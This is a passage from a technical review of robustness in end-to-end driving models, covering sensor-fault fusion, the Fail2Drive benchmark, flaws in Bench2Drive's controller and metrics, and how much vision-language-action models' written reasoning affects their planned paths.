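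- They can use estimated depth to place the camera features in a top-down grid, next to the LiDAR features. If glare spoils the depth estimate, the camera features end up in the wrong cells.
- They can plan separately from each sensor and reconcile the plans. This keeps a fault out of the other sensor's features, but the network can't combine partial evidence as closely.

TransFuser mixes features using attention weights that depend on what the features contain. It has no separate measure of whether a sensor is working, so if a cell takes 10% of its mix from a region covered in mud, that 10% enters the fused features along with the useful information.

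A fusion network may also learn to rely mainly on one sensor. If both sensors work in all the training recordings, training never rewards the network for switching between them. The camera has an advantage in cities because it shows the colour of traffic lights, which LiDAR does not measure.

RoboDriveVLM shows signs of this. Liao and colleagues damaged both camera and LiDAR data in every condition except darkness, where they left the LiDAR data clean because LiDAR does not need daylight. The version with LiDAR and radar still performed worst in darkness, with a path error of 0.57 metres, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 in the other five conditions. The camera-only version's error in darkness was 0.65 metres, so the extra sensors helped, but clean LiDAR data did not fully make up for the dark images.

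### Weighting sensors by their reliability

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of reliability before the fusion step. Its model, VG-SAF, trains on images and LiDAR data to which software has added eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of LiDAR fault. The software also records a damage level M for each part of the input, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).

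The network learns to predict an unreliability value V for each part. For its road and scene maps, the training target is

V = V for the clean input × e^(3M).

A half-damaged region should therefore get about 4.5 times its clean value, and a destroyed one about 20 times. Before fusion, VG-SAF multiplies the features in each cell by e^(−ηV), where η is a positive number set in training. If η is 0.5, the features keep 61% of their strength when V = 1 and 5% when V = 6. A second factor divides the weight between the two sensors as a whole, and each sensor gets at least 15%.

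Tao and colleagues tested the model in closed loop on the 36 Longest6 routes in CARLA. For each route, they drew a random fault for each affected sensor and applied it to every frame. The models in the table share the same encoder design, training data and waypoint decoder. The figures are driving scores over three runs.

| Model | Camera faulty | LiDAR faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty sensor alone | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
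| Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

Equal-weight fusion had one clean sensor in the first two columns, but it did no better than a model with only the faulty one. A second sensor is not a backup if the network always mixes in the damaged data. VG-SAF beat TransFuser in every column, with the largest margin when both sensors were faulty.

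The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The test faults came from the same catalogue that VG-SAF trained on, though with new random settings and sometimes greater severity. The comparison also has no results with both sensors clean, so part of VG-SAF's lead may come from better driving in general. A separate test with random and oval patches of damage, rather than the named faults, gives more direct evidence that the weighting helps. With about half of both inputs damaged, the median waypoint error was 1.3 metres without the weights and 0.3 metres with them.

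Tao and colleagues take TransFuser's lower score with a faulty camera as a sign that it relies more on the camera. This is weak evidence, because the 4.3-point difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The weights in their own model, which was trained to discount damaged data, show a clearer imbalance. When LiDAR damage reached 90%, the average weight on the LiDAR features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. When camera damage reached 90%, the camera's weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, so the almost useless camera still had more weight than the working LiDAR, which had 0.34.

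### Adapting the network during driving

Another approach is to adjust the network's weights after a fault appears. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation*, update about 0.11% of the weights, which takes 20 milliseconds on average. Each update serves two aims:

- It makes the perception outputs more decisive, since a damaged image tends to produce probabilities near 50%.
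- It brings the position that the model predicted from the previous frame closer to the position where the car actually is.

The second aim matters because a network can become confidently wrong about a foggy scene. The method also keeps the weights close to their recent average and cancels any update that does not improve the position prediction.

Across several models and kinds of damage, the method restored 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and removed 30.0% of the increase in collisions. On NAVSIM, where each scene allowed only one update, recovery was 9.3%. If a fault raised the collision rate from 0.2% to 1.2%, removing 30% of the increase would bring the rate down to 0.9%, so most of the added collisions would remain.

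The position check may also be less useful when the model drives the car. In the nuScenes tests, a human drove, so a difference between the predicted and actual positions could reveal a planning error. When the car follows the model's plan, it will end up roughly where the model predicted even if the plan was bad.

Liao and colleagues adapt RoboDriveVLM by making separate plans from the camera, from LiDAR and from all sensors together, then training the model towards the most probable plan. In darkness, this lowered the collision rate from 0.25% to 0.19% and path error from 0.57 to 0.50 metres. In the other conditions, the collision rate fell slightly while path error rose slightly. These gains are small in absolute terms. For example, a drop in the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.13% is only about two of the 5,689 frames.

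### Faults on a physical car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared offline results with the behaviour of a real car. The study applied 41 kinds of camera disturbance and 31 kinds of LiDAR disturbance, first to recordings and then to live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat. The test street had a 30 km/h limit, parked cars and no lane markings. The camera system was a small end-to-end network that output only steering. The LiDAR system was modular, with a separate planner and a hand-designed method for grouping laser points into objects.

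Camera disturbances made the steering erratic. Some disturbances caused only a small average error on recordings but led to lane departures or collisions on the road. This is partly because errors accumulate on the road but not on recordings. At 30 km/h, a car that points 1 degree away from the road's direction drifts about 0.7 metres sideways in 5 seconds.

LiDAR disturbances mainly caused the system to lose objects, while its position estimates stayed comparatively stable. In the simulated weather, for example, a laser point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 metres but only 37% at 50 metres. A distant car may then have too few points to form a group, while the points that remain on a nearby car are still in the right place. The number of lost objects poorly predicted whether the car would fail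 on the road.

This experiment does not show that cameras and LiDAR inevitably fail in these ways. The two systems differ in architecture as well as sensors, and they drove somewhat different routes. A camera-based modular system might also lose objects instead of steering erratically.

Closed-loop simulation can cover more of these faults without putting anyone at risk. Guo and Song describe a 2026 benchmark, Bench2Drive-Robust, that tests driving models with failing camera streams, errors in the ego status and delayed control. Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the physical car's camera network on disturbed images. The retrained network handled rain, glare and sensor artefacts better and drove no worse in normal conditions, so some of the original network's fragility came from its training data rather than its architecture.

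## Which designs fail when the road contains something new?

A driving model can also fail while all its sensors work, because the road contains something unlike anything in its training data. Most closed-loop benchmarks reveal little about these failures because they reuse the kinds of scenario and the simulated objects from training, so a high score may come partly from memorised responses. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, measures how much worse a model drives when one thing in a familiar scene changes.

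### One change per pair of routes

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, averaging 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One is an ordinary CARLA route, for example with a pedestrian crossing the road. The other makes a single change, such as replacing the pedestrian with a zebra. If a model reliably stops for the pedestrian but not for the zebra, the new appearance is the likely cause.

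The changes come from 17 new scenario classes in four categories:

- **Unusual behaviour:** the car has to do something that its training data rarely showed, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians who walk in its lane.
- **Going around:** the car has to pass an unfamiliar obstacle, an oddly parked car or an altered construction site.
- **Slowing down:** the car has to brake for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal or a stop sign with stickers on it.
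- **Distractions:** the car has to ignore something harmless, such as a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

Developers are not allowed to train on any of these scenarios. To check that the routes are solvable, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program that reads exact positions from the simulator. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes.

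The benchmark's summary score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate:

harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate).

On the changed routes, TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1%, so their harmonic mean is 2 × 75.4 × 61.1 / 136.5 = 67.5. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value and is zero if either value is zero.

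In the table, the arrows lead from the familiar routes to the changed ones. Each model drove every route three times.

| Model | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Harmonic mean | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1 → 31.4 | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3 → 27.6 | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion (vision-language-action) | Six cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0 → 46.0 | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
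| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo (vision-language-action) | One camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0 → 95.3 | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

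All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes, losing on average 22.8% of their success rate and 16.3% of their harmonic mean. A model that already fails most familiar routes can't get much worse, so a small loss doesn't necessarily show robustness. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but it was only 24.7 on the familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore looked for causes only in the four models with a harmonic mean above 70 on familiar routes. The next table breaks down their results on the changed routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

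| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |
| Going around | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Slowing down | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| Distractions | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |

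The models did fairly well when they only had to brake for something unfamiliar, though some animals still caused problems. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded better to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. The models did much worse when they had to wait, follow a pedestrian or find a way around an obstacle.

TransFuser++ had the highest overall score in the changed scenarios, but SimLingo, which uses a single camera and no LiDAR, was better at going around obstacles. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show that LiDAR helps with obstacles, where it would seem most useful. The results for individual scenario classes are also rough, because each of the 17 classes has only about six of the 100 pairs.

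### Failing to detect an obstacle and failing to act on it

A car can hit an obstacle because the network never detected it, or because the planner didn't respond to the detection. Fail2Drive has examples of both, sometimes in the same model.

On the fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed into it. Its architecture allows this because, as in the original TransFuser, the planning decoder does not use the detected bounding boxes. The training data also matter, because they contained only obstacles that a car could drive around. TransFuser++ still had the smallest loss of the four models on these routes, at 26.7%, while PlanT 2.0 had the largest, at 69.5%.

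TransFuser++ also failed at an earlier stage when there were unfamiliar obstacles in the lane. In one scene, the obstacle was clearly visible in the LiDAR points, but the network drew no box around it and the car did not avoid it. The harmonic mean for this class was 22.8 for TransFuser++ and between 11 and 12 for the other three models. Many of the new objects come from the same library as CARLA's standard ones, so a different graphic style is unlikely to explain the failures.

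The predicted boxes only partly show what information the planner can use. When a car was parked at an odd angle, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often drew its box at the angle usual in CARLA, but sometimes steered around the car anyway. The features may also contain information about an obstacle that has no box. Removing the obstacle's LiDAR points and checking whether the plan changes would test this more directly.

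The hardest obstacle was a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases it carried a life-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it was brick. The harmonic mean fell from about 100 to zero for all four models. SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and even detected a vehicle in it. LiDAR measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it, so TransFuser++ had the data to distinguish the wall from an open road, but it still failed. PlanT 2.0 receives no images and also scored zero, so the photograph can't fully explain the failures.

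Altering construction sites shows which cues the models depend on. In CARLA, a construction site has a large warning sign with cones behind it. Removing the sign lowered TransFuser++'s harmonic mean from 33.2 to zero, but SimLingo's only from 75.7 to 56.1. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned the sign's typical pattern of LiDAR points. That is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than LiDAR, and TransFuser++ already failed at most of the unaltered sites. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to zero when they were removed, even though the sign was still in the lane.

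Pedestrians walking along the lane caused a similar problem. SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases, sometimes while describing a car or cyclist that was not there. It had learned to follow a slow vehicle but did not apply this to people on foot.

### Why true object positions are not enough

PlanT 2.0 separates planning from perception better than any other model in the comparison. Its input is a list of boxes with exact positions, sizes and speeds, and a simple road map, so it cannot misjudge the distance to a listed object. Yet it lost 25.0% under change, more than any model that used sensor data. Accurate perception evidently doesn't help much if the planner has learned to respond to a fixed template.

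In the earlier PlanT 2.0 paper, Gerstenecker and colleagues found the template by editing the list of objects and observing how the plan changed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the model still planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the warning sign. Fail2Drive confirmed this behaviour in closed loop, where PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

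PlanT 2.0 had also memorised the shape of the lane change. PDM-Lite, which provided the training data, changes lanes in nearly the same way every time. Suppose it always moves 3.5 metres sideways over 14 metres of road. A car that starts the same lane change 7 metres from an obstacle will have moved only about 1.75 metres sideways when it reaches the obstacle, and will hit it. In the tests, PlanT 2.0 planned a good path at moderate distances but did not change lanes more sharply when the obstacle was close.

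Another edit exposed a shortcut based on the car's angle, similar to those based on its speed. PDM-Lite starts to overtake only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the recordings a car that has turned towards that lane can always proceed. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated PlanT 2.0's car while traffic was approaching. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenes they tested. Training on randomly rotated positions had weakened this effect but not removed it.

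These errors come mainly from the training data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles and demonstrations. They expect the same problems in sensor-based models that learned from the same expert. They did not retrain PlanT 2.0 with this added variety, so it isn't known how much it would help.

PlanT 2.0 is also limited by its architecture, because its object list leaves out roadside fences, which it repeatedly hit when making room for oncoming cars. The static objects in its training data came only from construction scenes, so training did little to teach it how a hay bale's size and position affect the path. The experiment therefore shows that exact object positions aren't enough, but it doesn't test a planner with complete knowledge of the scene.

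### Models that stop and models that push through

A model must decide to stop when the road is fully blocked, but the usual driving score does not always show whether it does. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested for this decision using two parked cars with a gap between them. They narrowed the gap in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero and ran each width three times. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, so after allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, they counted the four narrowest gaps, up to 2.07 metres, as blocked.

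The table shows the results for the blocked gaps. Its last column gives the harmonic mean on Fail2Drive's changed routes. The figures in that column for TFv6 and BridgeDrive, a newer diffusion planner, come from *AutoAgent0* (2026).

| Model | Stops in 12 runs | Runs with contact | Driving score at blocked gaps | Fail2Drive, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 | 67.5 |
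| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 | 74.8 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 | 61.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 | 78.3 |

SimLingo never stopped but had the highest driving score. A car that stops in front of the gap after 40% of the route scores 40, while one that pushes through, hits a vehicle once and finishes scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. BridgeDrive also pushed through, in one case moving a parked car by 55 metres, but it scored lower than the models that stopped. So neither stopping nor pushing through consistently leads to a higher driving score. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by including the success rate, which counts any route with a collision as a failure.

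BridgeDrive has the best score of these models on Fail2Drive's changed routes, but it never stopped at a blocked gap, while TFv6 always did. Both use cameras and LiDAR, and both learned from PDM-Lite's demonstrations, so neither the type of sensor nor the choice of expert seems to explain the difference. The planning decoder may explain it, because BridgeDrive generates its path by diffusion and TFv6 does not. But the two models also differ in other ways, and no experiment has swapped only the decoder.

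The results for PlanT 2.0 are a reason to be cautious about crediting such behaviour to architecture. The model has three sets of trained weights, and the table shows only one. The car stopped in 3 of 12 runs with that set and never stopped with the other two.

Stopping for parked cars also did not carry over to other situations that call for waiting. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked gap here but did not stop reliably at the fully blocked roads in Fail2Drive, where the obstacles were less familiar. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, it went ahead in all 29 cases where the gap between cars was too short. TFv6 waited in 6 of those cases and the rule-based expert in 13.

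To give credit for stopping, Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not).

A model that always stops gets 0.5. The expert averaged 0.74 across the parked-car test and two versions of the left turn, compared with 0.60 for TFv6, 0.49 for TransFuser++, 0.28 for SimLingo and 0.26 for BridgeDrive. When Bulat and colleagues varied the safety margins, the scores changed, but TFv6 remained the best learned model, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive remained the two worst.

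When a vending machine stuck out into the lane by 49 to 68 centimetres, the expert, PDM-Lite, hit it in all 36 runs, although there was always enough room to pass. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo also hit it every time. They may have learned to leave too little room from PDM-Lite, which passes very close to obstacles. But TransFuser++ also learned from PDM-Lite, and it passed cleanly in 8 runs, did not try to pass in 25 and hit the machine in only 3. HiP-AD, which learned from a different expert, passed cleanly in 20 runs.

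### What else differs between the models

Fail2Drive's pairs isolate the effect of a scene change on one model, but not the reason one model copes better than another, because the models differ in much more than architecture. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these differences. The last column of the table below gives the relative loss of harmonic mean on Fail2Drive. The loss for BevAD, a newer camera-only model, is calculated from the drop in its score from 85.3 to 74.9, as reported in *AutoAgent0*.

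| Model | Expert | Cameras | LiDAR | Extra labels in training | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Think2Drive | 6 | No | Objects, map, image regions | 17.6 |
| Orion | Think2Drive | 6 | No | Objects, map, language | 7.7 |
| HiP-AD | Think2Drive | 6 | No | Objects, map, depth | 15.1 |
| SimLingo | PDM-Lite | 1 | No | Language | 23.1 |
| TransFuser++ | PDM-Lite | 1 | Yes | Objects, map, image regions, depth | 16.5 |
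| BevAD | PDM-Lite | 6 | No | Objects | 12.2 |

Think2Drive is an expert trained by reinforcement learning. In the original Fail2Drive comparison, the four models that learned from it, including TCP, lost 12.4% on average, while the three that learned from PDM-Lite lost 21.5%. This gap is as large as most of the gaps one might attribute to architecture. It doesn't prove that Think2Drive's demonstrations are better, because the models that learned from it also drove worse on familiar routes and so had less performance to lose.

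The newer results also weaken the case for LiDAR. BevAD, which has no LiDAR, has a harmonic mean of 74.9 on the changed routes, practically the same as the 74.8 of TFv6, which uses it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced BevAD after a closed-loop comparison of common architectural patterns. The researchers found that designs that excel in open-loop tests often fail to drive robustly, and that the effects of the patterns depend on how engineers combine them.

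Whether a model has trained in the test town also affects its score. All Fail2Drive routes are in Town13, a large CARLA map, and almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from there. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left these data out of training and tested the model on long routes in the same town, its normalised driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. TransFuser++'s score fell by a similar proportion, from 4.9 to 2.1. Training in the town probably helps on both routes of a Fail2Drive pair, so it may distort the ranking of models more than it distorts each model's drop in score between the two routes.

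Flawed labels are another possible cause of failure. The supplement to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports that Bench2Drive's training data include labels for parked vehicles only in CARLA's Town12 and Town13. Where labels are missing, training penalises a detector for correctly finding a parked car. A model trained on these data may therefore miss parked cars because of the labels rather than its architecture.

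Random variation adds to the uncertainty. Bulat and colleagues repeated one route five times with identical settings and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. Fail2Drive reduces this noise by averaging over many routes and three runs, but it tests only one set of weights per model. The 2.7-point gap between TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 on changed routes is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Controlled ablations like Jaeger and colleagues' tests of the route input avoid most of these problems.

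### When the benchmark steers the car

A benchmark can also distort a comparison if its controller overrides the model's steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found in October 2026 that Bench2Drive's standard controller often did this. The controller computes one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the model's planned path and another towards the route target point. It uses the second angle if it is smaller or if the car is following its path badly. In some scenarios, the controller used the second angle in more than half of all frames.

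Suppose a model plans to steer 20 degrees to avoid a parked van, while the route target point lies 2 degrees to one side. The controller picks 2 degrees, and the car hits the van. If the model instead steers 10 degrees off course by mistake, the same rule corrects the error, and the model gets credit for the correction.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this rule off and retested UniAD and VAD on ten of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. They also tested a blind baseline that drives at a constant 5 metres per second towards the target point.

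| Model | Controller may replace steering | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 53.42 | 30 |
| UniAD | No | 19.76 | 0 |
| VAD | Yes | 52.37 | 30 |
| VAD | No | 52.49 | 30 |
| Blind baseline | – | 48.57 | 20 |

Much of UniAD's score on these routes came from the controller, while VAD's score barely changed. With the rule on, both models were less than five points ahead of a car that ignored its surroundings. With only ten routes, each success is worth 10 percentage points, so UniAD went from three successes to none. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD perceived road users and predicted their movements well but that its planner made little use of this information. If so, UniAD's main problem, like TransFuser++'s at the blocked road, is acting on what it detects.

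The effect is smaller on the full benchmark. After correcting both the steering and the position of the target points, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured driving scores of 37.6 for UniAD and 46.2 for VAD on all 220 routes. The usual published scores are 45.8 and 42.4. UniAD's score fell by about a fifth, rather than by half or more, but VAD now scored higher than UniAD.

This fault probably also affects UniAD's Fail2Drive result. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the version of UniAD supplied with Bench2Drive, whose code passes the planned waypoints to the standard controller. If the controller steered the car towards the target point on both routes of a pair, UniAD might respond similarly to familiar and unfamiliar obstacles because it avoided neither. Its harmonic mean for going around obstacles was 84% higher on the changed routes, but it rose only from about 7 to 13.

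However, Fail2Drive's main findings don't depend on UniAD. Excluding it changes the average drop in harmonic mean from 16.3% to 16.1%, and UniAD was not among the four models whose failures Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed. SimLingo does not use the faulty controller, and PlanT 2.0 uses its expert's controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check HiP-AD or TransFuser++.

They also found coding errors that made Bench2Drive's comfort score favour standing still even more. The code treated CARLA's 20 measurements per second as 10 and compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so almost any movement counted as uncomfortable. With these errors, the score had a 0.97 correlation with stationary time across eight models. Correcting them and scoring comfort by distance instead of time reduced the correlation to 0.06.

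### Do simpler tests predict driving ability?

Closed-loop tests are slow and, as these faults show, easy to get wrong. Open-loop tests are faster, but they help in choosing an architecture only if they rank the candidates in roughly the right order. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, argued that the usual open-loop measures, path error and collision rate, do not fully reflect driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* supports this for path error. Across seven models, path error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. Models with lower error tended to drive slightly better, but the link was so weak that it could easily be chance.

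The overall NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The calculation takes the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Three models had the same rank on both benchmarks, four moved by one place and one moved by two. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. The NAVSIM score multiplies the results for collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. A simpler formula that multiplies only collisions, staying on the road and progress gave the same correlation.

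SafeDrive fell two places, from third overall on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, although it had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The study attributes the drop to excessive caution, which CARLA penalises. This explanation is doubtful, because the comparison used the scoring protocol that leaves slow driving out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that overtook it.

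Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and they differ in sensors, image encoders and training data. The study also cites researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, who found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of architectures. The relationship did not hold between families, where engineers would most need it to compare designs.

A good score on familiar roads doesn't guarantee good driving on changed ones. For the seven learned models in Fail2Drive, the rank correlation between the Bench2Drive driving score and the harmonic mean on changed routes is 0.71. Among the four strongest, TransFuser++ ranks last on Bench2Drive but first on the changed routes. SparseDriveV2, which scores a large set of trajectories, had the highest Bench2Drive driving score of the eight models in the correlation study. But in the *AutoAgent0* tests,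 its harmonic mean on Fail2Drive's changed routes was 57.4, ten points below TransFuser++'s.

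## What does a language model add to a driving network, and what does its delay cost?

The models in Fail2Drive struggled with obstacles that were missing from their training recordings. Building the planner on a vision-language model might help, because such a model has already learned from large collections of images and text, which may cover things a driving dataset lacks, such as hay bales or road accidents. The model can also write a reason for its plan that engineers can read, but writing it takes time, and the reason may have little influence on where the car goes.

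### From camera images to words and a path

A vision-language-action model turns the camera images into tokens, which are vectors that each represent an image patch or a piece of text. The software adds tokens for the route instruction and the car's recent motion, and a language model processes the whole sequence. To write text, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

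Let x be the images, motion and route, c the written reasoning and a the planned path. The model can generate the path directly from p(a | x), or it can first generate the reasoning from p(c | x) and then the path from p(a | c, x). Written reasoning is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a 25-token sentence delays the path by half a second.

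Designs differ in how they get the path from the language model, which also determines how the text can affect the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes how AutoVLA, Orion and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo do this. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models.

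| Model | Source of the path | How text can affect the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The language model outputs action tokens, which stand for short movements | The text comes before the action tokens in the same sequence |
| SimLingo | Small output layers turn the language model's features into waypoints | The text comes before the waypoints in the same sequence |
| Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 | A diffusion planner uses the language model's features | Through those features |
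| Orion | A generative planner uses a planning vector from the language model | Only indirectly, because the planner does not receive the text |
| SteerVLA | A second model predicts waypoints | The second model receives a written instruction, but not the reasoning behind it |

SimLingo is small by current standards, with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. Orion also has a module that carries information over from past frames.

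### Where language helps

Gao and colleagues designed SteerVLA for rare situations. Its reasoning model describes the important road users and writes a detailed instruction, for example to brake hard and move slightly to the right before a stop sign. In one test, when an accident blocked the lane, the car slowed, waited for a gap in traffic and merged. On Bench2Drive, SteerVLA's driving score was 4.77 points above the best earlier method in the comparison, and its lead was 8.04 points on 11 rare types of scenario. SteerVLA was also trained on new labels that another language model wrote from the recorded paths, so the separate reasoning model may not account for all of the improvement.

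Ling and colleagues isolated the effect of generating text by running the same SimLingo network repeatedly over the Bench2Drive routes, with and without it. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, worsened it on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

BLUE, a small add-on trained to use SimLingo's internal features, decides in each frame whether to generate text. It raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. Part of this gain may come simply from generating less text, since text hurt performance on more routes than it helped. A version of the add-on trained for another model, CriticVLA, raised SimLingo's success rate only to 71.6%, so whether text helps depends on the model as well as the scene.

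Written reasoning also improved the paths of Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested it on 1,996 recorded scenes. On clean images, the average path error was 2.01 metres with reasoning and 2.31 without. Reasoning helped most in lane changes, where it reduced the error by 0.91 metres. They switched the reasoning off by limiting the model to a single token of text, which also reduced the computation before the path. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the reasoning.

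A pretrained language model does not guarantee robustness, though. SimLingo handled Fail2Drive's altered construction sites better than TransFuser++ did, but it lost more of its overall score than any other model that used sensor data.

### Describing things that are not there

When SimLingo ran into pedestrians walking along its lane in Fail2Drive, the text it generated often described a car or cyclist that was not there. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that SimLingo's harmonic mean in this scenario fell from 98.5 on familiar routes to 19.7. In one scene, the model planned a lower speed, but its text did not mention the pedestrians, and the car eventually hit them.

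Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language in the training data. The model had learned a few standard sentences about following other traffic and used them where they did not fit. The paired routes show that the change to pedestrians caused the collisions, but they do not show that the false sentences did. The network may have failed to recognise the pedestrians, which alone could have produced both a false sentence and an unsafe path. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by inserting a correct sentence in the same frame and checking whether the car brakes.

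Some of SimLingo's other shortcuts seem to arise without language. In one scenario, an emergency vehicle takes SimLingo's right of way. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo had noticeably more collisions, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done this in training. PlanT 2.0, which writes no text, had the same problem.

### Reasons that do not drive the plan

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call written reasoning functional if it improves the model's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In a human evaluation of a leading driving model, they found that better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths.

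*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes networks that produce text and a driving path from the same visual features. Because the path does not explicitly depend on the text, the text can be a plausible justification that had no part in the decision.

Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the models' own reasoning while the images stayed the same. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one that said the path was clear. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they also paraphrased each sentence without changing its meaning and subtracted the result:

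effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase.

Suppose the edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3. The change in meaning then accounts for the difference, 0.5 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 5 metres, the meaning of the text has a tenth of that effect.

In all four models, changing the meaning of the text had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues changed only the text, so this is causal evidence. A small effect isn't necessarily dangerous. The images still showed the pedestrian, and a good planner should not drive into a person because of one false sentence. But if the car would have stopped whatever the sentence said, the sentence does not explain why it stopped.

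*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link. Its tests inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either images or the car's past motion. Alpamayo 1.5 did not measurably respond to the reasons in any test. Another model, OpenREAD, responded slightly, but only without images.

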